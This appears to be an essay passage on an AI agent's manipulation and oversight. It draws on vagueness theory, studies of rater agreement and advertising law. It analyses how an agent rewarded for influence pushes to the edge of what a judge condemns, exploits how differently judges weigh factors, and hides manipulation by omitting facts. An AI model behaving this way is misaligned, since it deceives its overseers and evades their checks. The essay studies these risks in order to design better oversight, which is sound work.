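Degree theories allow statements to be partly true. The £180,000 message might be manipulative to degree 0.5, and the £210,000 message to a degree just below 1. If only degree 1 counts as clear manipulation, the agent's choice is the same as before. But degrees also make it possible to set a penalty that grows with the degree of manipulation, which would have the same shape as the random judge's expected penalty and would push the agent back toward the honest end.

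Such a penalty would need better rules for combining degrees of truth than the usual ones. In the most common version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, an either-or statement is as true as its truer half. Suppose the order in which a message presents information is manipulative to degree 0.5, and so is its appeal to regret. The statement that the message manipulates in one way or the other then also has degree 0.5, so an agent could add equally doubtful tactics without increasing its penalty.

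An agent that avoids only clear manipulation would send the same message under all three theories, though the theories differ on whether sending it breaks the ban. As with the panels of judges, the agent's behavior depends much more on who gets the benefit of the doubt than on which theory is right. If the agent may send only clearly acceptable messages, it has to stop at £150,000 under any of the theories. This fits the view of Stephen Schiffer, who set out his own theory of vagueness in 2001 and then, as Silk reports, denied that such theories have any implications for the theory of law.

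Raffman's own theory comes closest to excusing the agent. She holds that there are many permissible places to stop applying a vague word, none more correct than another. In a series of ballerinas' ages descending from 60, a competent speaker may stop using "old" at 33, 32, or 31.5. On this view, an agent that always picks the last permissible stopping place uses the word "manipulative" as competently as anyone. The objection has to be the moral one that the agent chooses its stopping place by what it stands to gain.

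### How clear is "clearly"?

The grey zone had sharp boundaries at £150,000 and £210,000, but ordinary usage doesn't set any. Let M(n) mean that the message with a figure of n thousand pounds is manipulative, and let CM(n) mean that it is *clearly* manipulative.

CM(400) is true and CM(120) is false. But a £1,000 difference seems no more likely to turn a message into a clearly manipulative one than into a manipulative one. So "clearly manipulative" has its own sorites series and is also vague. Its borderline cases include a message that makes an overseer wonder whether a colleague's approval of it was an obvious mistake or a defensible choice. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. Adding a second "clearly" gives CCM(n), "clearly clearly manipulative," which is vague for the same reason, and the regress has no natural end.

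Because of the regress, adding a middle category does not solve the problem. A division into manipulative, doubtful and acceptable messages has two sharp lines instead of one, and each further category adds another. Degree theories have a line at every number, to which Mark Sainsbury objected that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it." Defenders can reply that many sharp lines can model a vague boundary well, as a polygon with enough straight sides models a circle. Sainsbury himself holds that vague words have no boundaries at all, and that clear examples attract other cases much as magnetic poles attract iron. This is a plausible description of how people judge, but it leaves an overseer with no boundary to enforce.

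Supervaluationists face the same problem, since it is vague which ways of making a word precise are acceptable. In *On the Borders of Vagueness and the Vagueness of Borders*, Collins rejects Rosanna Keefe's version of supervaluationism for this reason. He looks to fuzzy logic for a solution, but fuzzy logic is a type of degree theory, so Sainsbury's objection applies to it too.

Crispin Wright has argued that higher-order vagueness is itself paradoxical. A simplified version of his argument starts from the £150,000 message, which is clearly not a clear case of manipulation. Suppose the £151,000 message were a clear case. If whatever is clear is also clearly clear, it would clearly be a clear case. The series would then jump in one step from messages that are clearly not clear cases to messages that clearly are, a sharp line that higher-order vagueness rules out. So the £151,000 message is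 not a clear case, and since this follows from clear premises, it is clearly not one. Repeating the reasoning another 249 times leads to the absurd conclusion that the £400,000 message is clearly not a clear case of manipulation.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that whatever is clear is clearly clear, which Williamson's margins give a reason to reject. If an overseer can know that a message is manipulative only from £211,000, and knowing that she knows requires another margin of £30,000, then she can know that she knows only from £241,000. The third level starts at £271,000, and no message in the series reaches an eighth level. Some clear cases are therefore not clearly clear, so the argument fails.

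These margins affect enforcement because each layer of review meant to protect the agent from mistaken punishment also raises the highest figure it can reach unpunished. Suppose the overseer punishes only clear cases, an appeals panel upholds a punishment only if the case was clearly clear, and a court upholds the panel's decision only if it was clear that the case was clearly clear. With margins of £30,000, the highest unpunished figure rises from £210,000 under the overseer alone to £240,000 with the panel and £270,000 with the court.

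Some philosophers doubt that there is a regress in which borderline cases have borderline cases of their own, and so on. Wright concludes that there are no definite borderline cases, so calling a case borderline is never compulsory. Raffman notes that nobody talks about borderline borderline cases, and that a minority of fluent speakers will draw a sharp line between yellow and orange. Defenders of the regress answer that people also avoid repeating "million" or "know," because the repetition is confusing, not because it is meaningless. An overseer has to stop punishing somewhere whichever side is right, so the dispute matters less to her than it might seem.

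### Is there a best acceptable message?

If acceptable messages shade gradually into unacceptable ones, there may seem to be no most influential acceptable message. An agent told to find it would then have an impossible task, and the argument about boundary pressure would not apply to anything real.

This conclusion might hold for an agent that consulted only the concept of manipulation, but training works with rewards. A rater with two buttons has to press one, even when the message is a borderline case. In a talk at the University of Pennsylvania, the philosopher Roy Sorensen described judges in the same position. If $3 million was a borderline case of excessive bail for Michael Jackson in 2004, nobody can know whether it was excessive, but a judge, unlike other people, still has to rule.

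A reward model trained on the raters' labels assigns a score to every message, including messages that no rater has seen. A language model with a length limit can write only finitely many messages, so at least one has the highest score. If training instead uses individual labels, and so works like the random judge, the expected reward still has a maximum. The "best message that still passes" therefore exists, if passing means escaping punishment in practice.

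The concept does not determine where that message lies. One group of raters might draw the line at £160,000 and another at £200,000, and new labels can move it. Precise wording would not remove the arbitrariness. Raffman argues in *Vagueness in Law* (2016) that when courts must draw sharp boundaries between nearly identical cases, it is because the phenomena are seamless, not because of the language of the law. A rule that no stated figure may exceed the most likely estimate by more than 10% is precise, but its author would struggle to explain why 11% is manipulation.

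### Degrees and factors

The savings series changes one number and keeps the rest of the message fixed, so its vagueness is a matter of degree. William Alston, in his textbook *Philosophy of Language* (1964), distinguished this kind of vagueness from uncertainty about which conditions a word requires and how they combine. His example of the second kind was religion. Belief in gods, ritual, prayer and a moral code all help to make something a religion, but nobody has settled which of them it needs or how much each one counts. The cases in Hart's penumbra are mostly of this second kind. Roller skates, for example, have wheels but no engine, and an airplane has an engine but does not use the park's paths.

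Manipulation is vague in both ways, but uncertainty about which factors count seems to cause more of the difficulty. This is why defenders of the three philosophical accounts of manipulation disagree about the appeal to regret, and would disagree even if they agreed exactly on its strength. Such uncertainty is common with words that matter in law. In *Has Vagueness Really No Function in Law?*, Lanius observes that even "heap" depends on the arrangement of the grains as well as their number, and that most legal expressions have indeterminately many dimensions.

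The earlier models measure pressure on a single scale, so they leave out what an agent can gain when a judge weighs one kind of pressure less than another. Let f measure how misleading a message is and e how hard it works on the reader's emotions, each from 0 to 10, and let influence be f + e. Suppose Ann condemns a message if 0.5f + 0.5e exceeds 4. The agent can then reach an influence of at most 8 without being condemned, whatever mixture it chooses. Suppose Ben, who minds deception more, condemns a message if 0.8f + 0.2e exceeds 4. The agent can now raise e to 10 and set f at 2.5, for an influence of 12.5. Ben accepts this message, but Ann would condemn it because it scores 6.25 by her formula. An agent trained on one person's judgments moves toward whatever that person weighs least, which other people may consider the worst part of the message.

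Searching widely makes an optimizer more likely to reach borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that unfamiliar cases are especially likely to be borderline, because people don't develop criteria for cases they see no need to decide. An optimizer that tries millions of messages will find combinations of tactics that nobody has had reason to classify.

### Can a vague rule guide anyone?

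Some legal philosophers defend vague rules. Endicott (1997) argued in his Oxford thesis that lawmakers cannot eliminate vagueness and that the uncertainty it causes is not marginal. His book *Vagueness in Law* (2000) adds that the law itself is vague, not only its wording. He later argued that a vague standard can be less arbitrary than a precise one, because legislatures often cannot justify the exact threshold they set. Jeremy Waldron defends vague rules from the point of view of the person who has to obey them. A law against driving at an unreasonable speed requires a driver in fog to think about visibility, the road and other people, and a good driver knows how to do that.

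Waldron's driver is trying to drive safely and uses the rule as a reminder of what to think about, whereas an agent rewarded for influence uses the word "manipulative" only to predict punishment. Vagueness might still restrain such an agent by making punishment hard to predict. Lanius concluded in 2019 that vagueness in law has only a strategic function. If nobody knows exactly who counts as drunk, motorists stay sober rather than risk punishment. The random judge deterred the agent in the same way, as long as the penalty was large and the verdicts were not too erratic. The encyclopedia even suggests that judges could settle borderline cases by lottery, weighted by how close each case comes to being a clear crime.

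Sorensen argued in *Vagueness has no function in law* (2001) that vagueness is not useful. He thinks people credit it with the benefits of generality. "Person" is general because it covers retirees, pianists and millionaires, which makes it useful for writing laws. Vagueness is a separate property, that of having borderline cases. In his view, relative borderline cases are useful because inquiry can resolve them, but absolute ones are not. He thinks absolute ones also force judges to be insincere, since a judge must assert a verdict she has no grounds to believe.

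Lanius replies that a judge giving a verdict both asserts a fact and declares someone's legal status. In hard cases the judge also makes new law, and so can sincerely decide a case that had no answer before. He adds that vague wording lets legislators leave some questions to people who will see the actual cases, instead of settling every question in advance.

Lanius's reply answers Sorensen's complaint about judges, but the complaint still applies to training data. When a rater labels a borderline message "manipulative," she is making a decision, but the reward model is trained on her label as if it were evidence of a fact. Delegation is also riskier here than in a court, because a vague ban lets the agent that benefits from a message decide first whether the message is allowed, and the overseer sees only the messages the agent sends.

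### Counsel and manipulation

Steven Byrnes goes beyond doubts about where manipulation begins. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he suspects that the concept itself is unsound. He thinks people trace each action back to somebody's free will and treat that will as uncaused. If Bob deceives a woman about what a button does and she presses it, people trace the act to Bob's will, not hers. But a person's desires always have causes, including hormones and other people's remarks. The better an AI can predict those desires, the less sense it makes to ask whether they are really the person's own.

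Byrnes adds that calling something "counsel" or "manipulation" partly expresses whether the speaker approves of it. People who are good at changing other people's desires mostly use that skill and call it inspiration or leadership, which is why there are books with titles like *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. An AI that wanted to avoid manipulation but also had other goals could describe its own conduct in equally favorable terms.

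Byrnes considers several other ways to draw the line besides penalizing any change in what a person values. One would count an AI as manipulating people if it pushed them away from what they would conclude after unlimited reflection. He thinks this is worth considering but does not know how to train a system to have the goal of avoiding such pushing. Another would require the AI to inform people without any stake in what they end up wanting, which would remove the premise that the agent gains from influence. He rejects this because nobody can explain a difficult new idea without caring whether the listener understands it, and what people believe affects what they want. His objection seems too strong for the water company, which could reward its assistant for how accurately the reviewer answers questions about the trial and ignore what she decides. It is stronger for advice on questions that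 nobody can yet answer.

Several commenters defend the concept. One describes deception, without mentioning free will, as saying something false or partial that predictably gives someone a wrong belief, which the person then acts on in a way that serves the speaker. This description covers the invented figure and probably the implied consensus. Byrnes accepts that precise concepts can capture many, but not all, of the associations of a confused one. Another commenter argues that any mind that divides problems among its parts must stop those parts from manipulating one another, so a natural concept of non-manipulation probably exists, even if nobody can yet state it. Others doubt that minds work like this, and point out that people often lose sight of a goal while pursuing a step toward it.

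A third reply is that there are clear cases, because people can consent to being changed, as they do in therapy or coaching. Another commenter objects that people who consented sometimes conclude later that their therapist or coach manipulated them. Clear cases can still exist without a principled line, just as heaps exist despite the sorites paradox. But if Byrnes is right, an AI that understands people very well may stop using the concept that separates the clear cases.

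The most practical suggestion is to let people judge what counts as a violation. A user could tell an AI not to influence her in any way she would consider manipulative, and to report doubtful cases so that she can decide. One commenter imagines giving this instruction to an AI that also has the goal of maximizing the number of pink ponies in the world. It would search for whatever produces the most ponies without her objecting, and might keep her from asking the question that would lead her to shut it down. The commenter calls the result severe manipulation, although the user would not agree.

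## How much people disagree about what counts as manipulative

The models of enforcement used an invented number for the width of the grey zone. Most real data on that width come from computer scientists who want software to detect manipulation. They need labeled examples, so they ask several people whether the same dialogue is manipulative and report how often the answers match.

### Agreement beyond chance

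The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. It can be high by chance. Two people who each accept 90% of messages at random will agree 82% of the time.

Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. Let P be the raw agreement between pairs of raters, averaged over all messages, and let P<sub>e</sub> be the agreement to expect if everyone answered at random in the same overall proportions. Then

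κ = (P − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>).

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Suppose three raters judge ten of the water company assistant's messages. All three call four messages manipulative and another four acceptable. They split two to one on the last two, with the majority calling one manipulative and the other acceptable. A unanimous message counts as 1. A split message counts as one third, because only one of the three pairs of raters agrees. P is (8 + 2/3)/10 = 0.87. Half of the thirty votes are "manipulative," so P<sub>e</sub> is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and kappa is 0.73.

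Now suppose the raters all accept eight messages, and each of the other two gets one "manipulative" vote. P is still 0.87. But because only 2 of the 30 votes are "manipulative," chance alone would produce an agreement of 0.88, and kappa is −0.07. Raw agreement is high even though no two raters called the same message manipulative.

Kappa can mislead too. Because it corrects for chance agreement, it can be low even when raw agreement is high, if one answer is much more common than the other. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) makes this point about chance-corrected scores for yes/no ratings of how humanlike chatbots seem. An overseer might reasonably be glad to know that three people accepted eight messages out of ten, even though that agreement adds little to kappa.

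Raw agreement and kappa can even move in opposite directions. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which evaluates how AI agents persuade, deceive and coerce one another, had two annotators rate each of 53 transcripts. They agreed 68% of the time (kappa 0.27) on which of four mechanisms of influence a conversation contained. Agreement rose to 76% but kappa fell to 0.14 when they judged whether an automated scorer had classified particular passages correctly. These figures imply that chance would have produced about 56% agreement on the first task and 72% on the second.

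For ratings on a scale, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and can treat a 4 and a 5 as closer than a 1 and a 5. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), two trained raters scored 17 conversations for manipulation from 1 to 5. They gave the same score to only six, yet alpha was 0.61. People can broadly agree on which conversations are more manipulative and still give most of them different scores.

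### Votes on films, reality television and court cases

In *MentalManip*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 17 college students whether dialogues from film scripts contained elements of mental manipulation. Three students judged each dialogue. For the final set of 4,000 dialogues, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.596, a level researchers conventionally call moderate. The team released one version of the data with only the unanimous verdicts and another with all the majority verdicts, so comparing the two shows which dialogues split the students two to one.

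| Students who answered "manipulative" | Dialogues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 2,016 | 50% |
| 2 of 3 | 802 | 20% |
| 1 of 3 | 283 | 7% |
| 0 of 3 | 899 | 22% |

The students disagreed on 1,085 dialogues, or 27%. An overseer who punished only the dialogues that every student condemned would punish 50% of this collection. One who followed the majority would punish 70%, and one who acted on any single objection would punish 78%. For more than a quarter of the dialogues, then, punishment depends on the enforcement rule, much as how far the agent could go depended on the choice between the 90% and 10% panel rules.

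These dialogues are not typical of films. Wang and colleagues found them by searching for phrases such as "you are too sensitive" and by using a classifier. They trained the classifier on their own verdicts about 1,378 dialogues that the language model GPT-4 had flagged as manipulative, and they had agreed with GPT-4 about only 464 of those. Ordinary film dialogue contains less suspicious material, so people would probably disagree about it less often.

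*SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) used conversations from the reality show *Survivor*, whose contestants scheme to stay in the game. Five students labeled 220 conversations among three or more people, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.429. This figure is not directly comparable with the one for films, because it covers eleven manipulation techniques and a label for no manipulation. If two students agree that a contestant is manipulative, but one labels it denial and the other evasion, they count as disagreeing.

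On average, about three of the five students agreed when a conversation was labeled non-manipulative, and 2.8 agreed on displays of anger. The average was only 1.8 for accusation and feigned innocence. The dataset records the label with the most votes, so it can record a technique that only a minority of the students chose.

Khanna and colleagues give conflicting accounts of which techniques were hard. Their main text lists accusation, denial and feigned innocence, but their summary of the students' feedback calls feigned innocence fairly easy and intimidation particularly difficult. The votes support the main text on feigned innocence. In one dialogue that the students found hard, a contestant asks during a quarrel, "Do you want to ask me that question again?" This could be a threat or mere irritation, and a transcript omits the tone of voice that would help to distinguish them.

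The highest kappa for a yes/no verdict on manipulation comes from LegalCon, a collection of 1,063 conversations from US courts and television court shows that Sheshanarayana, Magar and colleagues (2025) describe in *CLAIM*. The four researchers labeled the conversations themselves and checked their agreement on 100 dialogues. Kappa was 0.68 on whether a dialogue was manipulative and 0.59 on who the main manipulator was, and alpha was 0.41 on the techniques.

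The labelers had written the labeling scheme together and consulted the output of language models while labeling, so outside labelers would probably agree less. They also tried to keep only conversations on which a majority agreed. This makes sense for training a detector on reliable labels, but it removes the cases that would show how wide the grey zone is. It also leaves the detector untrained on the messages that a system under boundary pressure would produce.

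*CogManip* used scores instead of verdicts. Its 14 annotators were split into seven pairs, and each pair scored 240 dialogues between an AI assistant and a simulated user. They scored 15 strategies from 0 to 10, so a dialogue's total could reach 150. Even people who scored the same dialogues had different scoring habits. Some annotators gave totals ranging from 0 to 120, while most of the AI judge's totals lay between 20 and 40.

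*CogManip* therefore rescaled each annotator's scores to have the same average and spread. Across the 1,680 dialogues, the rescaled human scores had a correlation of 0.459 with the AI judge's scores. The paper treats this as strong evidence of consistency because a correlation that large would almost never arise by chance. With so many dialogues, though, even 0.05 would pass a standard significance test. A correlation of 0.459 means that either set of scores accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other.

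The rescaling also removes the information an overseer needs most. If one annotator always gives exactly twice the other's score, their rescaled scores match perfectly. But if both condemn every dialogue with a total above 40, they disagree about every dialogue the stricter annotator scores between 41 and 80. The agent could have any of these dialogues with the lenient annotator without being condemned.

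Raters agreed even more in a study that asked a narrower question. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), they looked for specific tactics in chatbots' replies to users who were saying goodbye, such as pressing them for a response or playing on their fear of missing out. Alpha was between 0.91 and 1.00 for every app. After dropping replies on which the raters disagreed, the researchers counted 37.4% of replies from five companion apps as manipulative. The raters only had to recognize the tactics, because the researchers had already decided that using them was manipulation.

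People can disagree even when the question is narrow. The lower of the two kappas in *Inter-Agent Influence* came from judgments about individual passages. Annotators disputed some of the scorer's labels, including "manipulation" for an agent that reframed a finding and "social engineering" for an agent that made a decision visible to managers. These tactics are milder than begging a user not to leave, and closer to the middle of the water company's list.

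### Four causes of a split vote

Raters may disagree because the concept is vague, they draw the line in different places, they lack relevant facts, or someone was careless. Only the first two causes make a case borderline, because the others disappear when raters are careful and informed.

We cannot separate these causes from the film votes alone, because the votes are consistent with no dialogues being borderline and with nearly half being borderline. Suppose that 73% of the dialogues were clearly manipulative and the rest clearly were not, and that each student independently missed manipulation 12% of the time and saw it where there was none 6% of the time. Three votes per dialogue would then produce almost exactly the counts in the table. The same counts would arise if 47% of the dialogues divided people about three to one in favor of "manipulative" and everybody agreed about the others.

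More raters would help distinguish the two explanations, which predict different vote totals. If 50 students rated each dialogue and the disagreement came from carelessness, the clearly manipulative dialogues would each get around 44 votes for "manipulative". If some dialogues divided people three to one, those would cluster near 37 votes and the others would get all 50. But a cluster near 37 could have several causes, so a study would also need to vary what the raters know and ask them more than once.

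| Cause | The same person judges again weeks later | Raters receive more facts |
|---|---|---|
| Vague concept | She changes some verdicts, mostly on middle cases | Most disagreement remains |
| Different thresholds | She repeats her verdicts | Most disagreement remains |
| Missing context | She repeats her verdicts if she fills the gaps in the same way | Disagreement shrinks |
| Carelessness | She changes some verdicts, even on clear cases | Most disagreement remains |

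Comparing how people rank the messages would distinguish two kinds of stable disagreement. If Ann and Ben rank the messages the same way but stop accepting them at different points, they have different thresholds. If Ann finds the appeal to regret worse than the anchored estimate and Ben finds the opposite, they weigh pressure and deception differently, which is the vagueness about factors that Alston described.

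Raters should also be able to answer "borderline" or "I need to know more." The students who judged film dialogues could choose "cannot decide" when asked about the technique or the victim's vulnerability, but had to answer yes or no on whether there was manipulation. A two-to-one vote might therefore come from three confident people or three who were guessing. A "borderline" option would show the difference, although what counts as borderline is itself vague, and some people would choose it to save effort. Having raters judge the same messages again would identify those people if they chose "borderline" for different messages each time.

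The students rated their confidence from 1 to 5, but those who felt surer did not agree with their colleagues more often. The correlation was −0.21, and with only 17 people the true value could easily be zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that some students habitually gave high ratings, and that people set different thresholds for manipulation. Comparing each student's confidence across dialogues would avoid the problem of habitual ratings.

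There is some evidence for each of the other causes. The scoring habits in *CogManip* suggest different thresholds, or at least different uses of the scale. Students who labeled film dialogues reported that long sessions made them see manipulation too readily. This is a shift in a person's threshold rather than a random slip. Showing each student the dialogues in a different order would keep the shift from affecting the same dialogues every time.

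The evidence on whether context helps people agree is mixed. Some students recognized famous films and so knew more about the characters than the excerpt showed. For *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026), a benchmark of how people manipulate information in conversation, two graduate students labeled 100 samples using the full evidence. They agreed on 83%, with a kappa of 0.782. This suggests that facts help, but they did not label the same samples without the evidence, so the benefit is unknown.

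*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) compared how much labels change with the annotator and with the amount of conversation the annotator sees. Its annotators were AI models, and its labels described how companion chatbots respond to vulnerable users rather than manipulation. The researchers had one model relabel a fifth of the dialogues with 4, 8, 12 and 16 turns of context. Replacing that model with a different one changed the labels three to five times more than quadrupling the context did.

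Missing context is especially important because an agent that writes to an overseer partly controls what she knows. If the water company's assistant leaves out the false alarms, every rater who reads only the message may find it acceptable. No one could then tell from kappa that the trial's logs would have changed their minds. Raters' carelessness helps the agent less, because averaging more votes reduces its effect, whereas averaging can't correct for a fact that all the raters lack.

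### Messages written to pass a judge

Nobody wrote these dialogues to get past the people who labeled them. Screenwriters often want the audience to notice manipulation. *Survivor* contestants have a reason to hide it from each other, but not from students reading a transcript later. *ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025) instructed chatbots to show manipulation tactics, to persuade a simulated user or simply to be helpful, and an open request for manipulation is likely to produce many clear cases. *CogManip* comes closer, because its assistants had hidden goals and were told not to mention them. But judges' verdicts didn't affect the assistants' training, and the annotators could read the assistants' private reasoning, which an overseer might not see.

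The subject matter also differs, since a quarrel between lovers in a film has little in common with a report to a project reviewer. Ratings of advertisements, nudges and political appeals would be a closer match. Courts already use consumer surveys to learn how buyers understand an advertisement.

How often judges split on a collection of messages depends on how many of the messages lie near the line. The judges' curve from the enforcement models has its midpoint at 6 and s = 0.5. With that curve and three judges drawn at random for each message, the judges will split on about 15% of messages spread evenly from 0 to 10. An agent that sends only the strongest message that passes will produce a different share of split votes, which depends on the enforcement rule it faces.

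| Messages | Pressure | Split votes among 3 judges |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over the scale | 0 to 10 | 15% |
| Chosen under the 90% rule | 7.1 | 27% |
| Chosen under the 50% rule | 6.0 | 75% |
| Chosen under the 10% rule | 4.9 | 27% |
| Chosen under one random judge, penalty 20 | 4.2 | 8% |

An ordinary collection understates how much people would disagree about the agent's messages under each of the three panel rules, and by a factor of five under the 50% rule. It does not understate disagreement under the random-judge rule, because few judges condemn the messages the agent sends under that rule. Existing collections may overstate disagreement if their creators searched for suspicious dialogues, as Wang and colleagues did, or understate it further if they dropped disputed dialogues, as Sheshanarayana and colleagues did.

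Kappa is the wrong statistic for messages that are all equally borderline, because it measures whether raters distinguish some messages from others. If 10% of judges would call each of an agent's messages manipulative, two random judges will agree 82% of the time, as often as the students who labeled film dialogues. But kappa will be about zero, compared with 0.596 for the film dialogues.

Researchers could test whether optimization pushes messages into the grey zone by training or instructing a system to write the most persuasive messages that one panel accepts. They would mix these with messages written without that aim and show them all to a second panel, large enough to reveal the full spread of votes. Half of the second panel would also receive the facts that the messages leave out. If this informed half split more often on the optimized messages than on the others, the system would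 have moved into the grey zone. If the informed half unanimously judged the optimized messages manipulative while the other half accepted them, the system would have produced clear cases of manipulation and hidden them by leaving out facts.

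## Advertising law: puffery, implied claims and the duty not to mislead

Companies have long paid advertisers to influence buyers under a vague ban on deception, so courts and regulators already ask panels of ordinary people what a persuasive message told them. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act has outlawed "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" since 1938 without specifying which acts count. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Colgate-Palmolive Co.* (1965), the Supreme Court described this standard as flexible and left its details to individual cases. Those cases bear mainly on Premise 2, that the overseer punishes only clear cases.

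### What regulators count as deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the Act. In a policy statement that sums up earlier decisions, the FTC (1983) set three requirements for deception. First, a seller's claim, omission or practice must be likely to mislead consumers. Second, those consumers must be acting reasonably in the circumstances. Third, the claim, omission or practice must be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC (2016) has since applied the same test to an advertisement's format, and a legal outline from the advertisers' association ANA (2025) still relies on it. The outline adds that the Commission need not prove actual injury.

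Sellers are responsible for what their advertisements imply as well as what they state. The FTC gives the example of a Listerine label that put the words "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" just before a line about colds and sore throats. This placement implied that the mouthwash could prevent or cure colds. If reasonable people could interpret an advertisement in several ways and one of those interpretations is false, the seller is liable for the false one, even if the main message is accurate.

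The water company's implied consensus would probably fail this test, because a reasonable reader could take it to mean that most of the engineers agree. The anchored message is harder to classify. The FTC warns that accurate text may not correct a misleading headline, because people may only glance at the headline. But it judges a message to professionals by what such readers know, and a project reviewer can be expected to read past the first line. The omission is deceptive if the remaining text gives a false impression, though the FTC does not treat every omission of useful information as deceptive. The appeal to regret mostly passes because it makes no false claim. The test therefore resembles the account of manipulation as trickery and barely addresses pressure.

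Puffery is exaggerated or vague sales talk that the law treats as not misleading because no reasonable buyer would rely on it. The FTC generally does not pursue puffery or subjective claims about taste or smell. It also does not protect buyers from every misunderstanding. For example, bakers outside Denmark may use the name "Danish pastry" even though a few people may believe that all of it comes from Denmark. However, the FTC rejected a company's argument that calling its television antenna an "electronic miracle" was puffery. It reasoned that the phrase, used alongside the company's other exaggerated claims, would make buyers more inclined to believe that the antenna was better than others.

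The FTC also looks at whom an advertisement targets. If a company sells a cure to terminally ill people, the FTC asks how an ordinary member of that group would understand the offer. Judging the advertisement by its target group partly fixes the flaw in a limit on average pressure, which allowed an agent to treat most readers gently and manipulate those who were easiest to influence.

### The price of proving an implication

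Competitors can sue over false advertising under another US statute, the Lanham Act. Beebe (2019), a casebook on trademark law, sorts these claims by how directly the advertisement states the falsehood. Clorox's advertisements were literally false because they misrepresented how fast a rival's plastic bags leaked. A DirecTV commercial was false by necessary implication because it could only be understood as falsely claiming that the company's picture quality was superior. Other advertisements are merely misleading because people draw a false conclusion from a statement that is true or ambiguous.

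A competitor who sues over a literally false claim does not have to prove that it misled people, because the court assumes that it did. If the claim is only misleading, the competitor needs evidence of how consumers reacted, and neither judge nor jury may rely on intuition. An advertiser who implies a falsehood instead of stating it therefore makes a lawsuit slower, more expensive and less certain, even if buyers end up with the same false belief.

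The FTC does not always have to meet this burden. It can often infer an implied claim from the advertisement itself, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Colgate-Palmolive* that it need not survey viewers before finding that a commercial tends to mislead. The same implied claim can therefore be risky if a regulator might challenge it but fairly safe if only competitors might.

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 instead judges a practice by its effect on the average consumer, defined as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Factually correct information can still be misleading if its overall presentation is likely to deceive this consumer and change a purchasing decision. The directive permits exaggerated statements that are not meant literally, which is roughly the exemption for puffery. When a practice targets a particular group, the standard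 is the average member of that group, as it is under the FTC's approach.

### Better ingredients, better pizza

The Fifth Circuit's *Pizza Hut, Inc. v. Papa John's International, Inc.* (2000) shows how the same slogan can be harmless in one setting and misleading in another. Papa John's adopted the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." in 1995. Two years later its larger rival, Pizza Hut, dared anyone to find a better pizza. Papa John's responded with a series of campaigns, the last of which compared ingredients. The advertisements said that Papa John's made its sauce from fresh, vine-ripened tomatoes while its competitors used remanufactured tomato paste, and that it made its dough with filtered water while the "biggest chain" used tap water. They ended with the slogan.

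Pizza Hut sued Papa John's in 1998. A jury found Papa John's slogan and its claims about sauce and dough misleading. It also found two of the three Pizza Hut commercials at issue misleading. The trial court barred Papa John's from calling its pizza or ingredients "better" and awarded Pizza Hut about $468,000. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the decision.

The court first considered the slogan alone. The Lanham Act covers statements of fact, which must be specific and measurable enough to be proved false. "Better pizza" does not meet that standard. The court recognized as puffery both boasts that no reasonable buyer would be justified in relying on and claims of superiority so vague that they express only an opinion. It saw no reason to treat two opinions joined together as a statement of fact.

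The comparisons changed this because they gave "better" a specific meaning. Alongside them, the slogan conveyed that Papa John's made a better pizza *because* it used fresh-packed tomatoes, fresh dough and filtered water. Pizza Hut admitted that all these differences in preparation were real. But the jury could conclude from the evidence that they made no measurable difference to the food, and so that true statements about the ingredients had created a false impression of their importance. The two sauces had nearly the same consistency and water content when they went into the oven. People said they preferred fresh dough to frozen but could not tell the resulting pizzas apart.

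Papa John's still won, because Pizza Hut had not shown that this impression tended to affect what people bought. The trial court had excluded one survey, about the slogan on pizza boxes. Two others concerned taste-test commercials, which the jury had found acceptable. Papa John's own research found that 48% of respondents believed it had better ingredients than other national chains, but not whether they got this idea from the advertisements or from eating the pizza. Pizza Hut also pointed out that Papa John's executives wanted people to believe the claim, but the court said this did not prove that buyers relied on it.

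The trial judge had also ruled that the misleading advertisements permanently tainted the slogan. The appeals court found that only 31 of the 278 disputed advertisements (11%) were about sauce or dough, and it saw no evidence that buyers thought of those 31 whenever they saw the slogan elsewhere.

This outcome supports Premise 2 but also complicates it. The appeals court accepted that some advertisements were misleading but punished none of them, because evidence of their effect on buyers was missing. An agent facing such an enforcer can go beyond borderline cases and commit clear violations, as long as they are hard to prove. The case also shows the risk of an overseer judging messages one at a time. A filter that checked only the slogan and approved "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." in 1995 would also have approved it in 1998, although the campaign around it had changed its meaning.

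The FTC might have decided differently. It infers that an implied claim is material if the seller meant to make it, so the executives' intentions could have counted against Papa John's. But it might not have brought a case, because it hesitates to do so when a product is cheap, often bought and easy to evaluate. Sellers of such products want repeat customers and have less to gain from deception. The reviewer in the water company's case decides once, on a project whose savings nobody has measured, so a seller's wish for repeat customers doesn't protect her in the same way.

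### Does anyone believe puffery?

Papa John's had spent over $300 million building goodwill in a slogan that the court said no consumer would be justified in relying on. The FTC quotes the Supreme Court's remark in another case that a company's willingness to advertise suggests it believes consumers are interested. Both can be true, because a slogan can make a name familiar without convincing anyone. But the spending is at least a reason to check whether people discount such claims as the law assumes.

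A few experiments have tested whether people believe puffery and implied claims. In *Is Advertising Puffery Believed?* (1980), Herbert Rotfeld and Kim Rotzoll found that many people who saw commercials believed the puffed claims in them. In *Comprehension of Pragmatic Implications in Advertising* (1977), Richard Jackson Harris had people listen to mock commercials and judge which claims were true. They often accepted implied claims as if the commercial had stated them, and warning them about the difference only partly helped.

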